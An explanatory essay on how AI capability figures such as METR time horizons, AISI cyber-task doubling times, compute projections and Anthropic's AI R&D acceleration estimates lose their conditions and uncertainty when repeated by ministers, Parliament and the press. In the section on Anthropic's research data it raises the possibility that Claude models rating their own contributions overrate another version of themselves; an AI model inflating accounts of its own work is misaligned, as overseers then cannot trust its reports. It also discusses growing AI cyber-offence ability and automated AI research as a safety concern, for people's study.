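The Safety Report also contains a second, less cautious picture of 2030. Its key points state that if capabilities keep improving at the current rate, AI will complete well-specified software tasks that take people multiple days. A few pages later, the report presents four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In "Progress continues", AI can do many professional tasks that might take a person a month. The two statements draw on different evidence, and the scenario covers more than software, but an official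 who looks up what happens if progress continues will find "days" in one place and "a month" in another.

### Whether the trend is safer to quote

One response to such noisy estimates is to quote the trend and ignore the level. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox argues that the slope of the curve is what counts, so it hardly matters whether the best model's horizon is 12 hours or 16. Fox appears to be one of the Safety Report's core writers.

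Fox is right about the level. With a seven-month doubling time, the difference between 12 and 16 hours is less than three months of progress. But the slope is also uncertain, and an error in it has a larger effect with every year of the projection. Fox gives a historical doubling time of about seven months and a possible newer one of about 3.5 months. Using the seven-month figure, he projects that AI will manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. With the 3.5-month figure, AI would manage a year's work in late 2028.

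Those dates also seem to depend on how weeks and years are converted to hours. If the starting point is 12 hours in February 2026, they fit a 168-hour week and an 8,760-hour year, which include nights and weekends. METR counts the time people spend working, so a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year would be more natural units. With those units and the same seven-month doubling time, the projection reaches week-long tasks in early 2027 and year-long tasks in mid-2030.

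A policymaker who copied only the three dates could not discover any of this. The explainer is otherwise careful. It links the chart to software tasks, describes the intervals as increasingly large, and warns that METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. But readers can easily miss how the unit of time is defined, which changes each date by about a year, because they assume they already know what "a week" means.

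### Growth factors without a starting year

The Safety Report's projections for training compute have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues begin their section on 2030 with forecasts that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by then without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. They soon add that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and that if this continues until 2030, models could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's.

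Compute that grows fivefold a year grows 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five, so the two figures may be the same trend counted from different years. The section also cites analyses in which compute can keep growing at its current rate until around 2030. But a reader could easily conclude instead that physical limits will stop growth at 125-fold, far short of the trend.

The choice between 125 and 3,000 matters a lot to anyone planning power stations or public computing budgets. The Safety Report puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million. At a constant price per operation, a 125-fold increase would raise that to about $60 billion, and a 3,000-fold increase to $1.5 trillion. Neither figure is a realistic forecast, because chips will get cheaper, but the second is still 24 times the first.

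Bengio and colleagues did better with algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. The evidence suggests a threefold improvement a year but is consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Their key points for the section give the whole range and leave out the threefold figure, which people could otherwise quote alone.

They then write that developers could match current capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030 if progress continues at the upper end of the range. But at that rate, a sixfold improvement each year, the reduction over four years would be about 1,300 times. A reduction of 10 to 100 times corresponds to an improvement of about twofold to threefold a year, which is the lower part of the range.

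This error could change a decision about legal compute thresholds. Suppose a capability that worries regulators requires 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Under the printed figure, developers would need 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP for it in 2030. At the true upper end of the range, they would need less than 10²² FLOP, an amount available to far more organisations.

In another case, the missing information did not yet exist when the document was written. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Four months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. The audit behind the corrections found errors in 43% of the original problems in those tiers. If the undergraduate-level problems were about as faulty as the rest, a model that answered correctly may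 have been unable to score 75% on the original test.

Officials could not have added that caveat in February, because Epoch AI had not yet done the audit. The forecast still made progress in mathematics look several years slower than it was. Anyone who quotes it now needs to state which version of the test it refers to.

### The UK's eight-month doubling time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. The report's opening paragraph includes the line "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". Versions of this claim have since appeared in a press release, a ministers' letter and the trade press.

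The doubling is in the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, as AISI explains in the next paragraph of its summary. Success rates can't keep doubling. The rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks, for example, had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%, and two more doublings would take it to 200%.

In the body of the report, AISI explains that it used METR's method with a 50% success rate and based the task lengths on experts' estimates. It describes eight months as "an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time could well be shorter. AISI also asks readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

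The body gives too little information to reproduce the eight-month doubling time. AISI reports that task lengths rose from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. A rise from exactly 10 minutes to exactly 60 would mean a doubling time of about 11 months. An eight-month doubling time requires about an elevenfold rise, for instance from 6 minutes to 68. "Less than 10 minutes" and "over an hour" are consistent with that rise, but also with many other doubling times.

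The UK government's press release made the claim more specific. It said that the duration of "some cyber tasks" that AI can complete was roughly doubling every eight months, and that the findings came from controlled tests and were not a prediction. It left out the 50% success rate. AISI had also written that expert-level cyber tasks typically need over 10 years of experience, but the press release changed this to "up to 10 years".

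### From eight months to four

On April 15, 2026, the UK's technology secretary and security minister sent an open letter to business leaders. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model the week before, and AISI had found it substantially better at cyber offence than any earlier model. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), cited AISI's assessment that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months previously.

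The sentence people copied, the one with the number, doesn't mention cyber capabilities, though the sentence before it does and the letter is about cyber attacks. The letter gives no range, success rate, test conditions or reference for the four-month figure.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, describes the newer estimate as an internal one from February 2026 and gives it as 4.7 months, which rounds to five rather than four. The ministers may have had a later figure that included Mythos, since AISI found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend. The letter doesn't give enough information to tell.

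The phrase "compared to every 8 months previously" also suggests that the pace doubled between one measurement and the next, but the two estimates cover different periods. The December report's task lengths go back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure applies only to the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but part of the drop from eight months may come from leaving out the slower early years.

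Later versions lost more detail. Computer Weekly kept AISI's name and the phrase "frontier model capabilities". *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, a summary by the trade association techUK, attributed the four-month figure to "AISI's latest report". A member looking for that report could easily have ended up at the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives eight months. In IoT Insider's version, officials said that "AI capability" in general was doubling roughly every four months.

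| Text | What doubles | How often | Limits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, opening of the summary | "Performance in some areas" | 8 months | "Some areas" |
| AISI, body | Length of cyber tasks at 50% success | about 8 months | Upper bound; experts' time estimates; not a forecast |
| UK government press release | Length of "some cyber tasks" | about 8 months | Controlled tests; not a prediction |
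| Kendall and Jarvis | "Frontier model capabilities" | 4 months, previously 8 | AISI's name |
| techUK | Frontier model capabilities | 4 months, previously 8 | AISI's name, with a vague reference |
| IoT Insider | "AI capability" | about 4 months | "Officials say" |

The missing details would not have changed the letter's advice, which holds whether the doubling time is four, five or eight months. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings. They pointed out that they would recommend the same steps against traditional attacks.

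The details matter to anyone who uses the number to plan ahead. AISI's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks. A year of progress from there would bring the horizon to about 45 minutes if it doubles every eight months, 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months, and 128 minutes if it doubles every four. After two years, the horizon at the fastest pace would be eight times as long as at the slowest. A hospital or law firm that reads "AI capability is doubling" may also expect the same growth in diagnosis or legal research, which AISI's cyber tests didn't measure.

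### Claims in Parliament

Members of the UK Parliament have quoted the Safety Report and AISI's research. In a House of Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief, a member said a key finding of the Safety Report was that AI capabilities were improving "more quickly than anticipated", and asked for a commission on superintelligent AI. But Bengio and colleagues had written that developments were largely consistent with the rapid trajectories in their 2025 edition.

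The case for a commission doesn't depend on this mistake, because progress can be fast enough to justify one even if experts expected it. METR's newer doubling times also supported the idea that the pace had picked up. But the mistake does affect the claim's authority, because the member presented the surprise as a finding of 100 experts from 30 countries, and those experts had reported rather little surprise.

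In another exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister went further and said AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over 18 months, "with continued growth almost certain". The claim may reflect private advice from AISI. But AISI stated that its published December report was not a forecast, and in May it wrote that its evidence could not show how the pace of progress would change.

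Capabilities did keep growing. But "almost certain" rules out a plateau, which the Safety Report considered plausible. A department that took the minister literally would have no reason to prepare for one, for example by avoiding long contracts that pay off only if AI keeps improving quickly.

### An official estimate that kept its uncertainty

AISI's May post shows that a government body can publish a striking number along with most of its uncertainty. It states the 4.7-month doubling time together with the task type, the 80% success rate, the starting date and the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It also gives an example sentence for interpreting a time horizon, which specifies the test setup, success rate and task type.

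AISI then describes the weaknesses of its analysis. It had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and few of those had measured human times. Mythos solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, so their intervals extended very far upward. The trend also depended on a small number of models, so AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

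That range is useful, but it shows only how much the answer depends on any single model, and readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. METR's 95% interval for its 131-day doubling time, about 3.5 to 5.3 months, is wider because it allows for a different choice of tasks. AISI's range would probably have been wider too if it had allowed for that.

Several things made this degree of openness possible. The post's writers had the raw results, so they could rerun the calculation without one model, which no minister's speechwriter can do. They had room for footnotes, and although they encouraged investment in security, they didn't have to persuade companies to act. The sentence with the main figure also contains its conditions, so journalists could quote both together. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quoted it in full, with the 80%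 success rate and the token limit.

AISI's token limit mattered more than the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. The May post had explained that the limit understated what models could do. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI post, reported that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

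The token limit has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens, and newer models make better use of them. Raising the limit increased the horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. AISI concludes that the doubling time depends partly on the limit testers choose, and recommends reporting how results change with it.

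Neither the companies that received the April letter nor the ministers could have known this. The four-month figure now looks more accurate than its critics might have expected, and could even be too slow for attackers with large budgets. But without the token limit, nobody could tell which attackers the figure applied to. A criminal group that can spend 50 million tokens on a target faces a different limit from one that can spend 2.5 million.

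Ministers can also avoid false precision by giving no number. When Britain and Australia agreed on May 25 to cooperate on AI security, the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* described AI's cyber capabilities as "advancing faster than ever before" and cited AISI's research without giving a doubling time. That was enough to explain why the two countries wanted to share test results and exchange staff, but an official deciding how soon to repeat a security review would need AISI's estimate and the conditions attached to it.

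## Capability numbers in the news and in forecasts

METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, so the 49 minutes in the estimate add almost no information. The limits aren't exact to the minute either. METR listed the same estimate again in January 2026 with an upper limit of 21 hours 8 minutes. The limits come from random resampling, so rerunning the calculation may be enough to explain the difference.

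That month METR published a note by one of its time-horizon study's main authors, who thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements. The author had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable, but the author saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Careful writers rounded the figure. Cotra wrote "about five hours". Huckins's (2026) MIT Technology Review article, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, gave around five hours, with a possible range of two to 20. A week before the article came out, METR had revised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. "Around five hours" was still right after the revision, but "4 hours 49 minutes" and the range of two to 20 hours were out of date, and the old range made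 the estimate look less certain than it now was.

Another website's AI-written summary of Huckins's article kept the range but wrongly described METR, an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, as MIT's research group.

### Misreadings of METR's chart

The first misreading on the METR author's list is that a time horizon is how long an AI can work on its own. AI Newspaper Today made this mistake in *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* when it told business customers about a model that could "sustain coherent work over 14 hours". The 14 hours is how long the tasks would take a person, and the figure probably predates METR's March correction.

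BestHub's *Anthropic Warns* reversed the trend, reporting that AI's "task-completion times are halving roughly every four months". Its own examples show task lengths rising, from 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half in March 2025 and 12 hours in March 2026. The last increase is three doublings in a year, or one every four months. Halving completion times would mean AI was getting faster at the same tasks, which METR's chart doesn't measure.

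A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than five hours. The METR author points out that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR's curve for the stronger Opus 4.6 predicts a 98% success rate only for tasks of about a minute. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate either. If an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

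The hours apply mainly to software and research tasks. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. On those tasks, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the harsher criticism that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This is a good reason to doubt the hours but a weaker one to doubt the trend, because Nguyen and Fithian found nearly the same ordering and spacing of models without using human times to set task difficulty.

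MIT Technology Review returned to the graph in November 2026, after METR's update. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine reported that AI was still improving exponentially at some tasks but was weaker at those that need judgment. It rightly asked how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to other work.

Newsroom America's summary also describes the tasks as ones people had completed, although most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. It gives the doubling time in the "original plot" as four months, but METR's original study found seven months, and the four-month pace came from later models. The new figure of 3.6 months looks like a large acceleration from seven months but hardly any change from four.

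Derek Thompson, a journalist who spoke to METR's staff about these misunderstandings, concluded that people at both extremes were misreading the chart. He expects AI to cause more chaos than sceptics believe but to have less economic impact than most enthusiasts predict.

### AI 2027 and the growth parameter

Forecasters use METR's chart to estimate when AI will reach a given ability. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It assumed that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

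A reasonable argument supports this assumption. An AI that could do everything people can do could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the doubling time would have to shorten at some point. The METR author accepts this argument but says there is little data on how quickly it will shorten.

The AI Futures Project's later forecasting model has a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which describes how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to the METR author, changing this one number can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050.

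A much simpler model shows how one number can matter so much. Suppose the time horizon is 5 hours in January 2026, the next doubling takes 4 months, and each later doubling takes g times as long as the one before. After ten doublings, the horizon is 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years. Those ten doublings take 4 × (1 + g + g² + … + g⁹) months.

| g | First two doublings | All ten doublings | Date of a 5,120-hour horizon |
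|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.4 months | 21 months | October 2027 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 months | 26 months | March 2028 |
| 1 | 8.0 months | 40 months | May 2029 |
| 1.1 | 8.4 months | 64 months | April 2031 |
| 1.2 | 8.8 months | 104 months | August 2034 |

After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only 1.4 months apart. A typical error in a single horizon shifts a date by about four months, so forecasters can't distinguish these cases from early measurements. Yet the cases' final dates differ by almost seven years. If g is 0.9 and the pattern never stops, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

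Newer results make the slowest forecasts less plausible. The horizon rose from Opus 4.5's revised 5 hours 20 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's working week in about ten months, which is nearly three doublings if the week is a 50% horizon. The task suite changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of doublings getting slower.

### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, posted METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter replied that the 25-minute figure was strong evidence against AI 2027's curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of the year. The commenter expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of 2025 and saw no way for another model to reach eight times its horizon.

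The commenter was right that AI 2027's curve was too fast. Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about 1.2 hours. Astra's, in September, was perhaps 4 hours, which would put the scenario's curve roughly nine months ahead of actual progress. But GPT-5 was a poor guide to progress over the rest of 2025. In November, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's on the same tasks.

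Another commenter noted that AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. A model that hadn't seen the answers would have levelled off at around 84% because some of the benchmark's problems were faulty, so missing the 85% target was weak evidence of slow progress.

Other forecasts predicted progress that was too slow. Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Astra seems to have reached 40 hours by September. In March, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

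The METR author thought the long-run trend mattered more than any single model's horizon, and stood by a projection that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 167 hours in about April 2027. The trend's accuracy for 2019 to 2025 didn't make it a safe basis for predicting a date in 2030.

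### Naam's comparison with company data

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart err in the other direction. In November 2026 he compared them with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 1, he projected an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI model. He said this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

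His better-known ratios, 33 and 41, compare the company data with projections for the same models. The ratios are 111 and 114 when measured against AI 2027's original curve. The gap for OpenAI therefore varies fourfold depending on the comparison.

Naam's projections are time horizons that he converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and were not measured by METR. If Astra's 80% horizon is about 4 hours, as METR's November update may imply, that is about 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

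The choice of success rate matters too, because "twelve minutes" and "two hours" can both be fair descriptions of the same agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the source of Naam's OpenAI data, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. If we take 2.8 hours as the middle of that range and assume a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon is a little over 2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, close to the figure implied by Naam's ratio.

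Critics reply that the tasks differ. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company and have results that a program can check. OpenAI's researchers hand over parts of real projects, which may depend on unstated context. Some may be impossible if, for instance, a file is missing.

Impossible tasks reduce a model's 80% horizon proportionally much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, so its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to 7 minutes, about a tenth of its original length, while the 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. If 20% or more are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

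Naam has responded to objections about impossible tasks and about his use of the Epoch index. He also agrees that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and sees this as a reason to forecast from company data instead. That is sensible for predicting when AI will do a company's research, since a failed task wastes time whatever the reason. But a large gap between two sets of tasks doesn't show that METR measured its own set wrongly, and METR itself has warned about such differences.

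Naam's claim about the pace of progress is less certain. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But OpenAI reports that success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If the slope is 0.6, that means the 50% horizon grew almost sixfold in seven months, a doubling time of under three months. If the slope is 1, it grew almost threefold, a doubling time of 4.6 months. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so all of these growth rates are uncertain.

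### The 19% slowdown

METR also produced the most quoted evidence that AI makes programmers slower. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought AI had cut it by 20%.

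The random assignment makes this good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these developers down, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. It is much weaker evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, and it can't show how later tools perform.

METR tried to find out with a second experiment. Developers from the first one now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considered these results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure time properly when people ran several AI agents at once.

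People who refuse to work without AI probably gain the most from it, so a study without them would understate the benefit. METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, unlike the models of early 2025.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that reported the second experiment as showing an 18% productivity boost. The posts presented an unreliable result as firm and probably understated the benefit. Their arithmetic was also slightly off, because someone who needs 18% less time for each task finishes 22% more tasks in an hour.

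In 2026, online commenters were still citing the first trial, without giving its date, as a reason to doubt workers' reports of large gains from AI. The trial is still a good reason for caution about such reports, because its developers mistakenly believed they had been faster, but the slowdown it measured is no longer good evidence about current tools.

In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers gave median estimates that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. Looking back to March 2025, around the time of the trial, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial covered different people and measures, but the contrast suggests that the newer estimates may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement.

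### Code written by Claude

AI companies have published figures for how much AI helps them, and the numbers have risen quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. In August, Benzinga (2026) quoted the company's phrase "large majority". Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) took its figure from an October securities filing.

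These percentages measure who wrote the code but not how much time the company saved, because engineers also plan, review, test and wait for experiments. If engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code and Claude reduced that to zero, Claude would be writing 100% of the code, but the engineers would finish their work only about 1.7 times as fast (1 divided by 0.6).

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

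Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Directly below the chart showing this increase, Anthropic warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Tom's Hardware quoted the eightfold increase with a different baseline, 2021 to 2025. Code per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make the same multiple a stronger claim. The article did note that Anthropic's figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public.

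A measure that overstates productivity can still provide useful evidence. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code implied that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. By the third quarter, according to Infobae, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures count code the same way, output rose more than fivefold in a few months, but productivity probably did not rise that much.

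Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the company meant. One interpretation is that AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything from coding to meetings. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely. But someone who sped up a single task fourfold could also report "4x", so readers can't tell from the number alone which kind of gain was meant.

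The newest figure covers more than code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model might overrate the contribution of another version of itself, or count work as "led by Claude" when a person had made the important decision earlier. Having people rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings would help show how large these errors are.

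Forecasters are already extrapolating Anthropic's internal research data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may have nearly automated it by the end of that year. A straight line through only the February and August figures would reach 50% around February 2027, while an S-shaped curve would reach it around October 2026. Todd may have used more data, but the projected dates still depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

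### The reported doubling of progress at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an outside check on some of these claims, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

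Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 |
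| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | a range of estimates |
| Index, including models from all developers | 1.4 times | not given |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how task difficulty varies. Changing those choices can lower the estimate to 1.1, or almost no acceleration, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

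A different trend line can also change the explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fitted quite well. METR rejects the idea of a jump alone, but this version combines a jump with faster growth.

The lower estimate of 1.4 times could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish, so the public index figures don't fully explain its judgment of "about twice".

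News reports often shortened this to a claim about AI development in general. Chan and Huamani (2026) began their Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by stating that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. They mentioned "well specified tasks" only further down, where they explained that progress on messier work might be slower.

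Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's November article described METR's study as claiming that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. This attributes the whole speedup to AI, but METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the total pace doubled, 80% of the increase would correspond to a 1.8-fold speedup from AI. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the summary's claim omits the 80% figure, which was a subjective estimate.

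Mowshowitz kept the range of 1.3 to 3 times but called it a confidence interval. METR had given it as the range of values that wouldn't surprise them, allowing for evidence and doubts that no formula covers. The only confidence interval in the table is the narrower one for the index.

Other writers included the important limits even in short pieces. EconoTimes put both the measure and the starting date in its headline, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Lorica's two-minute article, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), included the range of 1.1 to 2.9, the lower estimate with other companies' models, and the 80% guess. He still concluded that the finding was significant.

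Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and journalists could not restore it. The company said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did disclose where the redactions mattered, so readers know that the published numbers are only part of its case.

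Brinsa reports a larger number from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, finding that problems including its sample size and wording left it with little value as evidence about risk.

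Some published claims had understated the acceleration. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga repeated this, along with the company's statement that it was now less confident in the assessment. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true value was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

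"Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with both 1.97 and 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

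## Reporting rules that keep the source and uncertainty attached

Most standards for reporting AI results are voluntary. Anthropic was free to write "not yet by a factor of 2" when its central estimate was just below two, and METR could only suggest better wording afterwards. Most standards are also written for the people who run the tests, with little guidance for the officials and journalists who repeat the results.

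### What the standards ask testers to report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The guide describes itself as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. The last of its three parts, on analysing and reporting results, covers uncertainty, sharing data and qualifying claims.

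Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft should go further by having testers report how much each task's result varies between runs and not present a single run as proof of a reliable ability. It points out that two AI agents can both succeed 70% of the time but fail differently. If one always fails the same 30% of tasks, a company can give those tasks to people. If the other fails different tasks on each run, somebody has to check everything. In the Princeton researchers' own tests of 14 models, with five runs per task, accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024 but reliability had barely improved.

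NIST's companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a range is unlabeled, readers can't tell which accuracy it describes.

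The uncertainty range also depends on the statistical method. NIST analysed 22 models with a technique that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The technique gave scores similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST asks testers to disclose those assumptions.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published guidance for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks them to give standard errors or intervals with their results. It also asks them to record the model version, settings, test code version and hosting company. The host matters because some run a model with a shorter memory or with its numbers stored less precisely, which can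 make it less capable.

Good testing practice can increase a score's margin of error. Under the guidance, testers should try out prompts on one part of a benchmark and report results only on another, typically 20% to 30% of the questions as a rule of thumb. On a 198-question test with a score of 85%, that leaves 40 to 59 questions and raises the margin of error from about 5 points to between 9 and 11. A careful tester may therefore publish a larger margin of error than a careless one, and readers can't see why unless they know how many questions counted toward the score.

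Some of the guidance repeats the checklist from *Measuring what Matters* almost word for word, such as the advice to give "a precise and operational definition" of what a test measures. Bean and colleagues wrote the checklist for people who create benchmarks, and they ask anyone who adapts an older test to explain the changes and compare scores on the two versions. A reader needs that comparison to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a corrected test.

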